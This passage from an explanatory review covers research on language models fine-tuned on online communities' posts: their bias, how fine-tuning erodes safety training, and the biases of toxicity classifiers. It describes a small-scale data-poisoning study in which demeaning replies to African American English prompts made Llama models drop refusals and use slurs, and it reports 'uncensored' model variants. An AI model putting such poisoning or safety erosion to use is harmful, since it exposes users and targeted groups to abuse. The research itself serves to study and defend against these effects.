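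This is a good result for a subject that never appeared under that name in the models' training data. But the small samples erred in both directions, and over many draws they averaged 39.9% positive, which was closer to the true figure than the models' estimates. Those estimates varied less but were slightly wrong, and generating more reviews would not have corrected them.

Another experiment by Feldman and colleagues shows how large such an error can get. A single model trained on reviews with all star ratings reproduced the overall distribution of ratings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996. But when prompted with "No vegetarian options", it generated mostly positive reviews, although most real reviews with that phrase are negative. The correlation between generated and real ratings was −0.63. The generated ratings peaked at four stars, as they did in GPT-2 before fine-tuning,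 so the positive skew probably came from the base model. Language models of this kind also tend to handle words like "no" poorly. Feldman and colleagues solved the problem by training a separate model for each star rating, but forum posts have no star ratings by which to separate them.

There is some evidence that earlier training can help as well. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, fine-tuned BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on news from particular outlets. They compared the probability it gave to each answer in a survey about Covid-19 with the share of that outlet's audience who chose the answer. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news and 0.24 for a simple word-sequence model trained on the same news. The earlier training and the news together therefore predicted opinions better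 than either alone. However, these were opinions about the pandemic rather than about groups of people, and the text came from journalists rather than from the people surveyed.

Direct scoring is therefore the better starting point for a researcher who wants to know what a community says about a group, as long as enough posts name the group. It takes fewer resources, and anyone can read the posts behind the average. The case for using a model is strongest for groups that the posts rarely mention, but there its answers also depend most on the base model, whose attitudes the community may not share. Someone who plans to release the model, however, needs to know what it writes, which they can't learn by scoring the training posts.

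### Forums that nobody can survey

CommunityLM's models can only continue text. *Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5, and to eight Reddit forums, five about politics and three about diet. Surveying the forums' members would have been slow and costly, so the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a substitute for them.

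He et al. gave GPT-4o batches of 50 comments from each forum and had it write questions, along with the answers the forum's members would supposedly give. They used the open-ended questions to fine-tune a model for each forum and the multiple-choice questions to test it. They compared the fine-tuned models with the original model, which was told which forum's opinions to give. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with GPT-4o's.

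| Model and forums | Fine-tuned | Told the forum's name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, politics | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1, diet | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| GPT-3.5, politics | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-3.5, diet | 66.2 | 64.9 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped only GPT-3.5 on politics, and that gain disappeared on topics absent from the training questions (62.6% against 64.2%). The original models evidently already contained a good deal of information about these forums.

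Agreement with GPT-4o may also not mean that an answer is correct. To check, He and colleagues tried posting the questions in the forums for members to answer, but moderators immediately deleted the posts and some forums banned the researchers' accounts. They also had people familiar with the subjects search the forums for relevant posts and then answer 20 of the political questions and 10 of the diet questions. These people agreed with GPT-4o on 50% to 75% of the questions, depending on the forum. The lowest figure was for a support forum for people with eating disorders, where the fine-tuned Llama model agreed with GPT-4o on 72.1% of its test questions. The 50% is very rough because it is based on only ten questions. Still, GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the answer key, so the model may have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's account of the forum rather than the forum's own views.

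Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steer-Bench*, applied a similar method to 30 pairs of contrasting forums, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. The best of 13 models agreed with GPT-4o's answers about 65% of the time, and people familiar with the forums did so 81% of the time. (The people chose between two answers per question, which may have made their task easier.)

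Both tests are about which opinion a community holds, for instance on whether transgender athletes should compete according to their gender identity. A model could give the community's usual answer every time and still write about transgender people with far more or far less contempt than its members do.

### Comparing tone with real posts

Real posts are a better standard for tone than surveys. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3 on between 2,900 and 10,000 tweets from each of six Twitter communities focused on dieting and body image. They discarded generated tweets that closely resembled real ones, which largely avoids CommunityLM's copying problem. For most of the communities, the fine-tuned model's tweets had a distribution of Detoxify scores closer to that of the real tweets than did tweets from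 the original model with 250 examples in its prompt. The comparison left out tweets with scores below 0.05, so it does little to show whether the models wrote the right proportion of harmless tweets.

The most toxic tweets came from the community opposed to eating disorders. Tweets from the community that promotes eating disorders were less toxic, but its model gave the most worrying answers of the six models to a clinical screening questionnaire. Even a model that matched both communities' toxicity perfectly would therefore mislead readers about which is more dangerous.

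In the RedditPersona experiment, fine-tuning brought the sentiment of the replies much closer to that of real comments. Ghaffari and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify which community each reply was meant to come from. They had collected comments from 112 forums but trained and tested each adapter on only the ten largest communities under its way of grouping users. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.13 and 0.26, compared with about 0.10 for guessing, so the replies showed few signs of a specific community.

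Sentiment also improved about as much when Ghaffari and colleagues pooled all the communities. Pooling worked badly in CommunityLM, where Jiang and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model on both parties' tweets and began the prompts with "As a Democrat, I think" or its Republican equivalent. The model correctly predicted which party felt warmer for between 38% and 55% of the items, well below the 70% from always guessing Democrats. The difference makes sense because Ghaffari and colleagues measured general mood, while Jiang and colleagues measured attitudes toward named people and groups. A model that praised the people a forum insults, and vice versa, could still match the forum's overall distribution of sentiment.

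*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) compared real and generated reactions to specific events. The researchers collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit forums on 2,166 news articles about Covid-19 from 2020. They then had two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, write a comment on each article, without fine-tuning either model. Some prompts gave only the article, some added the forum's name, and others also included the forum's description of itself and asked the model to reason step by step. GPT-5 labeled the attitude and tone of the real and generated comments.

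Naming the forum in the prompt brought the models' average attitudes closer to the forums' real averages, but it helped much less with individual articles. The share of the models' comments with the right attitude (positive, negative or neutral) stayed between 59% and 63% under every kind of prompt. This is partly because forum members disagree with each other. Even the most upvoted real comment had the right attitude only 68% of the time by this measure. The models also remained too negative about news that the forums had not received negatively.

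Sarcasm is the clearest example of a good average with poor individual predictions. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments were sarcastic 37% of the time when the prompt contained only the article and 22% of the time with the fullest prompt. However, the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the real reactions to the same article fell from 36% to 31%.

The benefits were also uneven across forums. When the prompt went from simplest to fullest, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone better for 71 forums and worse for 103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved on 88 and got worse on 88. An average over all 207 forums would hide these changes, though many of them could be due to chance, since each forum had only about eleven posts in the test.

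### People who don't post

A model that matches a community's posts may not match its members, because many members never write anything. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, started with 15,160 Twitter accounts that survey respondents had given them. Only 52.4% of the accounts had ever posted a tweet.

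Joseph and colleagues compared the tweets of 1,129 people about Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns or vaccines with the same people's survey answers. Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of the people whose tweets seemed to favor masks or vaccines had opposed them in the survey. Some had changed their minds in between, but people's answers to repeated surveys were much more consistent over similar periods. The study deliberately included similar numbers of supporters and opponents, so the 30% figure would probably be lower in an ordinary sample. Neutral opinions almost never showed up in the tweets, although 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines. A model trained on posts will therefore tend to make a community sound more decided than it is.

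Researchers often narrow the selection further. CommunityLM's tweets came from people who followed politicians of only one party, while the survey covered anyone who identified with the party. CARE represented a forum's reaction to an article with at most five comments, those with the most votes. This can easily leave out the views of a minority within the forum, perhaps including members of the group under discussion.

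Ratings of Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, illustrate how such selection can skew results. Both CommunityLM models rated Yang highly. Scoring the tweets directly also put Yang first among the 16 public figures for Democrats and third for Republicans, so the enthusiasm came from the tweets. In the survey, however, Democrats gave Yang an average of 49.3, the lowest rating of the ten Democratic politicians on the list. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Twitter users are unrepresentative in this respect.

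### Right about the parties, wrong about the groups

CommunityLM's test did not count the error about Yang. Republicans gave Yang an even lower rating, 29.2, so a prediction that Democrats were warmer was correct however much both models overrated Yang. The same can happen with social groups. These are some of the average ratings from the survey:

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
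| Black people | 76.2 | 66.5 |
| White people | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Hispanic people | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| Asian people | 69.0 | 63.4 |
| Transgender people | 63.2 | 35.1 |

Jiang and colleagues' test compares the two numbers in each row. Bias depends on the gap between two numbers in the same column, such as the 10.7 points between Republicans' ratings of white people and Black people. Suppose the Democratic model's average sentiment were 0.1 for Black people and 0.3 for transgender people, and the Republican model's were −0.2 and 0. The test would mark both predictions as correct because the Democratic model's score is higher for each group. Yet both models would score transgender people above Black people, while members of both parties rated Black people higher in the survey.

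He, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Tweets*, added a comparison within columns. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on the tweets of 20 communities, identified by the news outlets that users shared, and had each model rank the same 30 people and groups. They also trained each model on tweets from other communities that its own community often retweeted, which brought the rankings closer to the survey than earlier methods did.

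But the survey had not asked anyone which of these communities they belonged to. He and colleagues therefore estimated each community's opinions by mixing the average ratings of liberals and conservatives in proportion to its liberal and conservative tweets:

community's rating = (liberal share × liberals' rating) + (conservative share × conservatives' rating)

Two of the communities had the same share of liberal tweets, 83%. One mostly shared ABC News and C-SPAN, and the other Apple News and local papers from Florida and Seattle. The formula gives them nearly the same opinion of all 30 people and groups. If one of them was much more hostile to transgender people, a model that reproduced this hostility would have scored lower.

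## Experiments that change the training data

Suppose someone fine-tunes a chatbot on a forum's posts, and it then writes more contemptuously about Muslims than about Christians. The obvious explanation is that the posts were contemptuous and the model learned to imitate them. But the contempt may come from pretraining, the model's original training on a very large body of text, in which case it would have appeared without the forum posts. Fine-tuning may also weaken the safety training that most chatbots receive to keep them polite, even if the posts are harmless.

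Learning and erosion both predict more abuse after fine-tuning, so testing the model before and after isn't enough to choose between them. Researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Experiment | Learning | Inheritance | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on harmless text instead | No new bias | Same bias before and after | Bias appears anyway |
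| Remove the hostile posts | Bias shrinks | Bias stays | Bias stays |
| Start from a model without safety training | Bias still appears | Bias is there from the start | Nothing to wear away |
| Fine-tune several models on one corpus | Models become alike | Models keep their differences | Each returns to its level before safety training |

If safety training only suppresses habits learned in pretraining, then any behavior that emerges when fine-tuning weakens that safety training comes from pretraining. Loss of safety training can't explain the results of the six community models, however, because they were built on GPT-Neo, which had none.

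### Popular tweets and control tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, the best-known experiment with a matched control corpus, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether trivial, popular posts damage a model more than other posts do. From a million public tweets, they selected "junk" tweets with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and control tweets with more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens.

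The researchers used four instruction-tuned models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and three smaller Qwen models. They continued pretraining each model on the tweets for three passes, then briefly instruction-tuned it so it would still answer questions properly. They mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions to see whether a larger share of junk did more harm.

Llama 3 8B was affected most strongly. The table gives its scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For the two risk scores, GPT-4o rated how far the model complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench and HH-RLHF datasets. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations.

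| Measure | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, AdvBench | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Risk, HH-RLHF | 57.2 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |

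Reasoning got worse with every increase in the share of junk data, as one would expect if the junk itself causes the decline. The safety risk measured on AdvBench, however, barely changed between 0% and 20% junk, rose by 20 points between 20% and 50%, and then stayed about level.

The control tweets did harm too, raising the AdvBench risk from 61.4 to 68.0 and the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about halfway to its final value. The model without tweets had the same round of instruction tuning as the others, so that step can't explain the difference. The psychopathy result occurred only in Llama. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same score never rose above 2.6 with any mixture of these tweets.

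### The choice of control

Long tweets that nobody liked are an unusual comparison because they are the opposite extreme from the junk. Xing and colleagues therefore ran several variations, and a revised version of the study added random tweets and C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. Here are the AdvBench risks for Llama 3 8B after training on each kind of text.

| Training text | AdvBench risk |
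|---|---|
| None | 61.4 |
| Long tweets, however popular | 61.2 |
| Tweets without reactions, however long | 64.8 |
| Long tweets without reactions (the original control) | 68.0 |
| Popular tweets, however long | 71.2 |
| C4 web pages | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 |
| Tweets that GPT-4o-mini rated high-quality | 83.8 |
| Tweets that GPT-4o-mini rated junk | 84.4 |
| Short, popular tweets (the original junk) | 88.8 |
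| Short tweets, however popular | 89.8 |

The size of the effect attributed to junk data depends on the control. Training on short, popular tweets gives results 20.8 points worse than the original control, 13.6 points worse than web pages and only 5.7 points worse than random tweets. Training on unselected tweets would therefore cause most of the same harm.

Shortness also seems to matter more for safety than popularity does. Short tweets raised the risk to 89.8 and long ones left it unchanged, while popular and unpopular tweets differed by only 6.4 points. However, random tweets scored much worse than either popular tweets or those without reactions, even though they include both kinds and everything in between. The more likely explanation is that the score varies a good deal between training runs, although moderately popular tweets may be the most harmful.

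The tone of the tweets explains little of this. When GPT-4o-mini sorted them by quality, the junk tweets had an average Detoxify toxicity score of 0.054 and the high-quality tweets 0.017, yet training on either set gave nearly the same risk. If the model had just learned toxicity from the tweets, training on the high-quality set should have given a lower risk. For safety, at least, the results fit better with fine-tuning eroding the model's existing safety behavior.

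In two of the other models, the original control tweets also raised the risk by more than half as much as the junk did. In Qwen2.5 7B, the risk rose from 37.8 to 43.2 with the control tweets and to 44.4 with the junk. In Qwen3 4B, it rose from 23.2 to 39.0 with the control tweets and to 46.4 with the junk.

The damage was also hard to repair. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained Llama on up to 50,000 more examples of instructions and answers, but its AdvBench risk was still 17.4 points higher than that of the model trained without tweets.

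None of this measures bias between groups. The researchers did not compare what the models wrote about different groups or score their output for toxicity, and a model can fail a safety test by explaining how to break into a house without disparaging anyone. The study is useful here mainly for its controls, which Wald and Pfahler's experiment lacked.

### Ordinary instructions

Tweets are informal and some are rude, but Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, chose text with nothing obviously wrong with it. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small instruction-tuned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers for tasks such as summarizing a text. The fine-tuning took one pass through the data on a free or cheap rented processor.

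Each model then continued 2,400 prompts. A thousand were chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings, and another thousand were among the most toxic in it. The other 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion, with 100 for each. A hate-speech classifier scored the outputs, and those above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs.

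| Model | Before instruction tuning | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Gemma 2 2B had been the politest of the six, and a dataset about summaries and general knowledge made it ten times as likely to produce toxic text. It is hard to see how the model could have learned this from Dolly. (The prompts were deliberately provocative, so the rates are higher than users would normally see. On the random prompts alone, the model went from 0.2% to 1.4%.)

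Hawkins and colleagues suggest two tests for future work. If the models had forgotten their safety training, each should drift back to the rate it had before instruction tuning. If they were picking up patterns from the new data, they should all approach the same rate.

A rough check of their own figures supports both ideas a little. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B returned almost exactly to their earlier rates. But Gemma 2B went from the lowest rate of the four before instruction tuning to the highest, and Llama 2 went from the highest to the lowest, which forgetting alone doesn't predict. The six models also became more alike, with rates ranging from 0.6% to 6.3% before tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it.

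Both processes may contribute. Dolly's answers always follow the instruction, so a model may learn from them to continue any prompt rather than decline. The content of its continuations would still come from pretraining. A single pass over one dataset isn't enough to determine whether both processes are involved.

### Race, gender and religion prompts

The increase was uneven across subjects. These are the percentages of toxic outputs before and after Dolly for the five models that got worse:

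| Model | Race | Gender | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 → 6 | 4 → 10 | 1 → 5 | 9 → 6 |
| Gemma 2B | 1 → 8 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 5 | 3 → 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 6 | 0 → 4 | 1 → 10 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1 → 9 | 5 → 15 | 2 → 4 | 5 → 11 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 1 → 8 | 5 → 8 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 7 |

For Gemma 2 2B, the pattern resembles the one before instruction tuning, when the rates were 12% for race, 11% for religion, 9% for gender and 7% for age. The model seems to have returned to its earlier behavior, with the same subjects among those with the highest rates.

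Each subject had only 100 prompts, though, so one percentage point is a single output. If a model's true rate were 10%, chance alone would often give anything from 5% to 16%, so the difference between 6% for gender and 10% for race could easily be chance. These rates also compare whole subjects rather than groups within them. Because the race prompts cover several races at once, the results don't show whether the model became more abusive about Black people than about white people.

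### Models that people share

Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, for others to build on. Hawkins and colleagues tested twelve of these variants, two for each of the same six models. Their toxicity was hard to predict from their descriptions. An "uncensored" Llama 2 produced toxic text for 10.0% of prompts, up from 6.3%, but a Gemma 2 2B modified to stop refusing requests reached only 0.8%, up from 0.6%. Llama 3.1 produced toxic text for 7.2% of the most provocative prompts, compared with 10.2% for a Chinese variant and 5.7% for a German one.

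A model's overall rate could stay stable while its rate on one subject changed. One variant of Phi-3 rose only from 3.5% to 3.9% overall, but from 1% to 10% on race prompts. A jump that large would be unusual by chance in a single comparison, but a few striking changes are to be expected among 48 comparisons.

None of the twelve variants came with safety test results. A user who knew the original model was polite would probably have assumed the variant was too.

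### What carries over from pretraining

To test whether a fine-tuned model inherits bias from its pre-trained model, researchers have to change the pre-trained model. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) did this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a variant of the fill-in-the-blank model BERT. They fine-tuned it to predict a person's occupation from an online biography and to classify comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not.

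Before fine-tuning, the researchers had the model complete sentences such as "My gay friend is ___" for 50 identity terms (words that name a social group) and measured how negative its suggestions were. After fine-tuning, they measured how much more often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that contained each term. For the biographies, they compared how often the classifier recognized the occupations of people described as "she" and as "he".

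They then altered the model before fine-tuning. In some runs they added random noise to its stored word meanings, and in others they applied a method to remove bias from those meanings. The most drastic version had no pretraining and started from random weights.

These changes affected the classifiers' bias rather little, though they should have affected it a great deal if bias mostly carries over from pretraining. The biases of classifiers with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 across occupations and 0.64 across identity terms, so pretraining mattered more for identity terms. Removing bias before fine-tuning also had almost no effect on the occupation classifier, which remained 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she".

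Steed and colleagues also estimated how much each source of bias contributed, with a regression of roughly this form:

log(classifier's bias) = a + b₁ × (bias before fine-tuning) + b₂ × (bias in the fine-tuning data) + other factors

For the toxicity task, the bias in the data was the share of comments rated toxic among those mentioning a given term. A 10% increase in that share was associated with a 6.3% increase in wrongly flagged comments. A large increase in the model's negativity toward the term before fine-tuning was associated with an increase of only 3.7%.

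### Deleting the names

Pretraining did matter when Steed and colleagues cleaned the fine-tuning data by deleting every comment that mentioned any of the 50 identity terms. A classifier without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias (the correlation with that pattern was 0.09), but the pretrained classifier kept nearly all of it (0.93). The pretrained classifier labeled the single word "gay" as toxic even though the word never appeared in its fine-tuning data.

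Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned from web text that "gay" is used as an insult. Fine-tuning then trained the model to label insults as toxic, which led it to treat "gay" as toxic too. If so, the classifier's bias came from the new labels and the old associations together, and it makes little sense to divide that bias into separate shares for fine-tuning and pretraining.

One result appears to contradict the finding that changes made before fine-tuning don't last. Steed and colleagues report that Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reduced bias in a later task by first fine-tuning the model on another task with a bias-reducing objective. They then replaced the model's final layer and fine-tuned it again without that objective. The two results are compatible because this remedy is itself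 a round of fine-tuning and changes the whole model, whereas the method Steed and colleagues tried only edits word meanings.

All of these models are classifiers, which assign labels rather than generate text. A text generator can express bias in many more ways, but the finding about deletion probably still applies to community models. Feldman and colleagues found something similar when they removed a phrase from their restaurant reviews. If someone deletes every forum post containing the word "Muslim", the model will probably still learn much of the same information from the remaining posts.

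### Removing toxic text before training

Deleting hostile text may help more before pretraining than after it. Testing this on a full-size model takes a lot of computation, because each variation requires another pretraining run. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) instead pretrained small BERT-like models on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children and Wikipedia. Each run took around 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for a full-size model.

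Despite the childlike theme, classifiers (including Detoxify) flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model on the original text and three on altered versions:

- One version left out all the flagged sentences. The model became clearly less biased and slightly worse at language.
- Another left out the same number of harmless sentences. The model became worse at language by about as much, but its bias did not fall nearly as far.
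- In the last, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the flagged sentences in inoffensive words while keeping their meaning. The model became slightly better at language, and its bias fell only a little.

The experiment is convincing because it includes a version trained without some of the harmless sentences. Models trained on less text are weaker, and weaker models tend to score lower on bias tests, so without this comparison, a drop in bias after filtering could have been a side effect of the smaller corpus. The models also had no safety training, so their bias can't be due to the erosion of that training. They acquired part of it from the toxic sentences.

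Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting helped so little because Llama added its own style and biases to the text. A simpler possible reason is that rewriting that preserves a text's meaning also preserves its stereotypes. For example, the claim that women can't drive is still a stereotype when it is worded politely.

The researchers measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, averaged over two standard tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. An unbiased model would prefer each about half the time. Models don't generate text in these tests, and a preference for stereotypes is not the same as a hostile tone. The researchers repeated one of their other experiments with several random starting points and got consistent results, but they did not do this for the toxicity experiment. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then confirming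 those methods on larger models.

### The cost to minority speech

Filtering toxic text out of the training data can make a language model worse at predicting other text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) trained models on web text from which they had removed everything above a chosen toxicity score. The models' predictions got worse as the cutoff got stricter. On the test set that the filtered models predicted worst, the average loss (the −log p of the correct token) was 3.16 with a cutoff of 0.2 and 3.52 with a cutoff of 0.05. The stricter filter thus reduced the probability of the correct token by about 30% on average.

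They also separately checked passages about people of different genders and ethnicities, and tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Filtering reduced the models' coverage of both. Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on text by and about marginalized groups, so a filter removes more harmless text of this kind.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested a range of detoxification methods, including some that steer a finished model away from toxic words as it writes. By both automatic measures and human ratings, the detoxified models produced worse text when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority group. They trace this to accidental patterns in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. If most comments that mention gay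 people in that data are abusive, a method based on it will treat any mention of gay people as a sign of toxicity.

A toxicity score doesn't measure this kind of harm, so a model that becomes vague or incoherent whenever somebody writes to it in African American English may well have an excellent score. Filtering a gay community's forum posts by toxicity score could remove its jokes and reclaimed slurs, leaving a model that is polite about gay people but no longer writes like them.

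### Keeping toxic text in

Some researchers go further and argue that a model needs to train on toxic text to avoid producing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a series of models with about a billion weights each. They gave every model the same amount of C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

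At each step, a language model holds a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept i as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, where each v is a direction of length 1. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the concept became more common. If the direction for toxicity overlaps little with others, one can push the model away from toxicity without changing much else.

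They tested this by finding the parts of each model that best distinguished toxic from harmless text and shifting the values of those parts as the model wrote. They compared this steering with other methods, such as asking for respectful output in the prompt. The table gives average toxicity scores from Perspective, from 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about 13 minority groups.

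| Method | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Request in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without detoxification, the model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained on clean data. With every detoxification method, it ended up less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The benefit was greatest when 4chan posts made up around 10% of the training data and shrank beyond that. Strong steering made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little such effect and still left it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model.

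These results do not justify fine-tuning on 4chan, because the posts were part of pretraining and the good results depend on a correction afterward. Without the correction, the model scored 49.5. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training bypasses a model's capacity for abuse without deleting it, and that ordinary fine-tuning can bring the abuse back. Hawkins and colleagues found further fine-tuning on unrelated data very damaging, but Li and colleagues did not try it on their corrected models.

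The averages also combine all 13 groups, so they could hide a wide gap between them.

### A few toxic examples about one group

The results so far concern large amounts of text. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) instead tested the effect of adding a small number of racist examples to otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data. They mixed between 4 and 200 exchanges into several thousand instructions from Dolly. In each exchange, a prompt in African American English receives a demeaning reply. They then gave the fine-tuned models the same prompts in African American English and standard English, and scored the replies with Detoxify. The scores below are for two Llama 3.2 models and appear to be multiplied by 100.

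| Toxic examples | Ordinary examples | 1B: African American English | 1B: standard English | 3B: African American English | 3B: standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

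In most cases, toxicity rose more for African American English than for standard English, sometimes far more. Learning from the training data must be part of the reason, since the toxic examples were tied to African American English and so was most of the increase in toxicity.

The effect of the number of toxic examples is much harder to explain. With 15,000 ordinary examples, 50 toxic ones affected the larger model far more than 200 did, while the smaller model showed the reverse. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the larger Llama had the higher score for African American English at only three of the six amounts they tried. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and several runs per amount would have shown how much of the variation is chance.

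This gap also differs in kind from those in the earlier experiments, because the prompts vary who appears to be writing rather than whom the model writes about. A model could respond rudely to speakers of a dialect and still describe Black people in the same terms as everyone else, although that did not happen here.

Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the replies for ten stereotypes about Black people. It found them even where Detoxify scores stayed low. After four toxic examples, Qwen2.5 1.5B had a toxicity score of 0.7, and GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of its replies. The share was only slightly higher, at 42%, with 200 toxic examples among about 4,000 ordinary ones. Abbas and colleagues list no figure for Qwen with no toxic examples, so it is unclear how much the toxic examples raised the share.

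Before this fine-tuning, the Llama models refused requests for racist text. Afterward they complied, often on the first attempt, and used racial slurs that appeared in none of the added examples. They must have learned these slurs in pretraining, and the new examples weakened whatever had kept the models from using them.

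## Tests of the scoring tools

If a model's replies about Muslims score as more toxic than its replies about Christians, the difference may come from the replies or from the classifier that scored them. Perspective and Detoxify were trained on online comments, so they can associate a group with abuse much as a community model can. VADER gives negative scores to some groups' names, such as "poor people". Measuring a model's bias with these tools therefore also requires knowing the tools' own biases.

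### How naming a group raises the score

Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw's early classifier rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic just because they named an identity. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw described this problem in 2018 in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*.

The training data can explain such a mistake. Suppose 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 60% of those containing the word "gay" are, because people on that site mostly use it as an insult. The odds of a toxic label are then 1 to 9 for comments in general and 6 to 4 for comments with the word. A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word would give "gay" a weight of

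log[(0.6 / 0.4) / (0.1 / 0.9)] = log 13.5 ≈ 2.6

The other words in "I am a gay man" are about as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones, so their weights are near zero. The classifier starts from log(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.2, and adds 2.6 for "gay" to get 0.4, which corresponds to a toxicity score of 0.6. Modern classifiers also use the surrounding words, but they can learn that "gay" is harmless in some sentences only if their training data includes enough of those sentences.

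Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce this bias, and the "unbiased" version of Detoxify learned from the competition's comments. It does not always do better. Andrade, Nery and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, scored "You're white" and "You're black" with three toxicity classifiers:

| Classifier | You're white | You're black | Difference |
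|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Detoxify | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Detoxify, unbiased version | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Ordinary Detoxify scores both statements as highly toxic. The unbiased version corrects most of the error for white people but hardly any of it for Black people, so the gap between the two scores is more than six times as large. This shows that the unbiased version isn't always fairer, though one pair of sentences can't show which version is fairer in general.

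### Terms for disability

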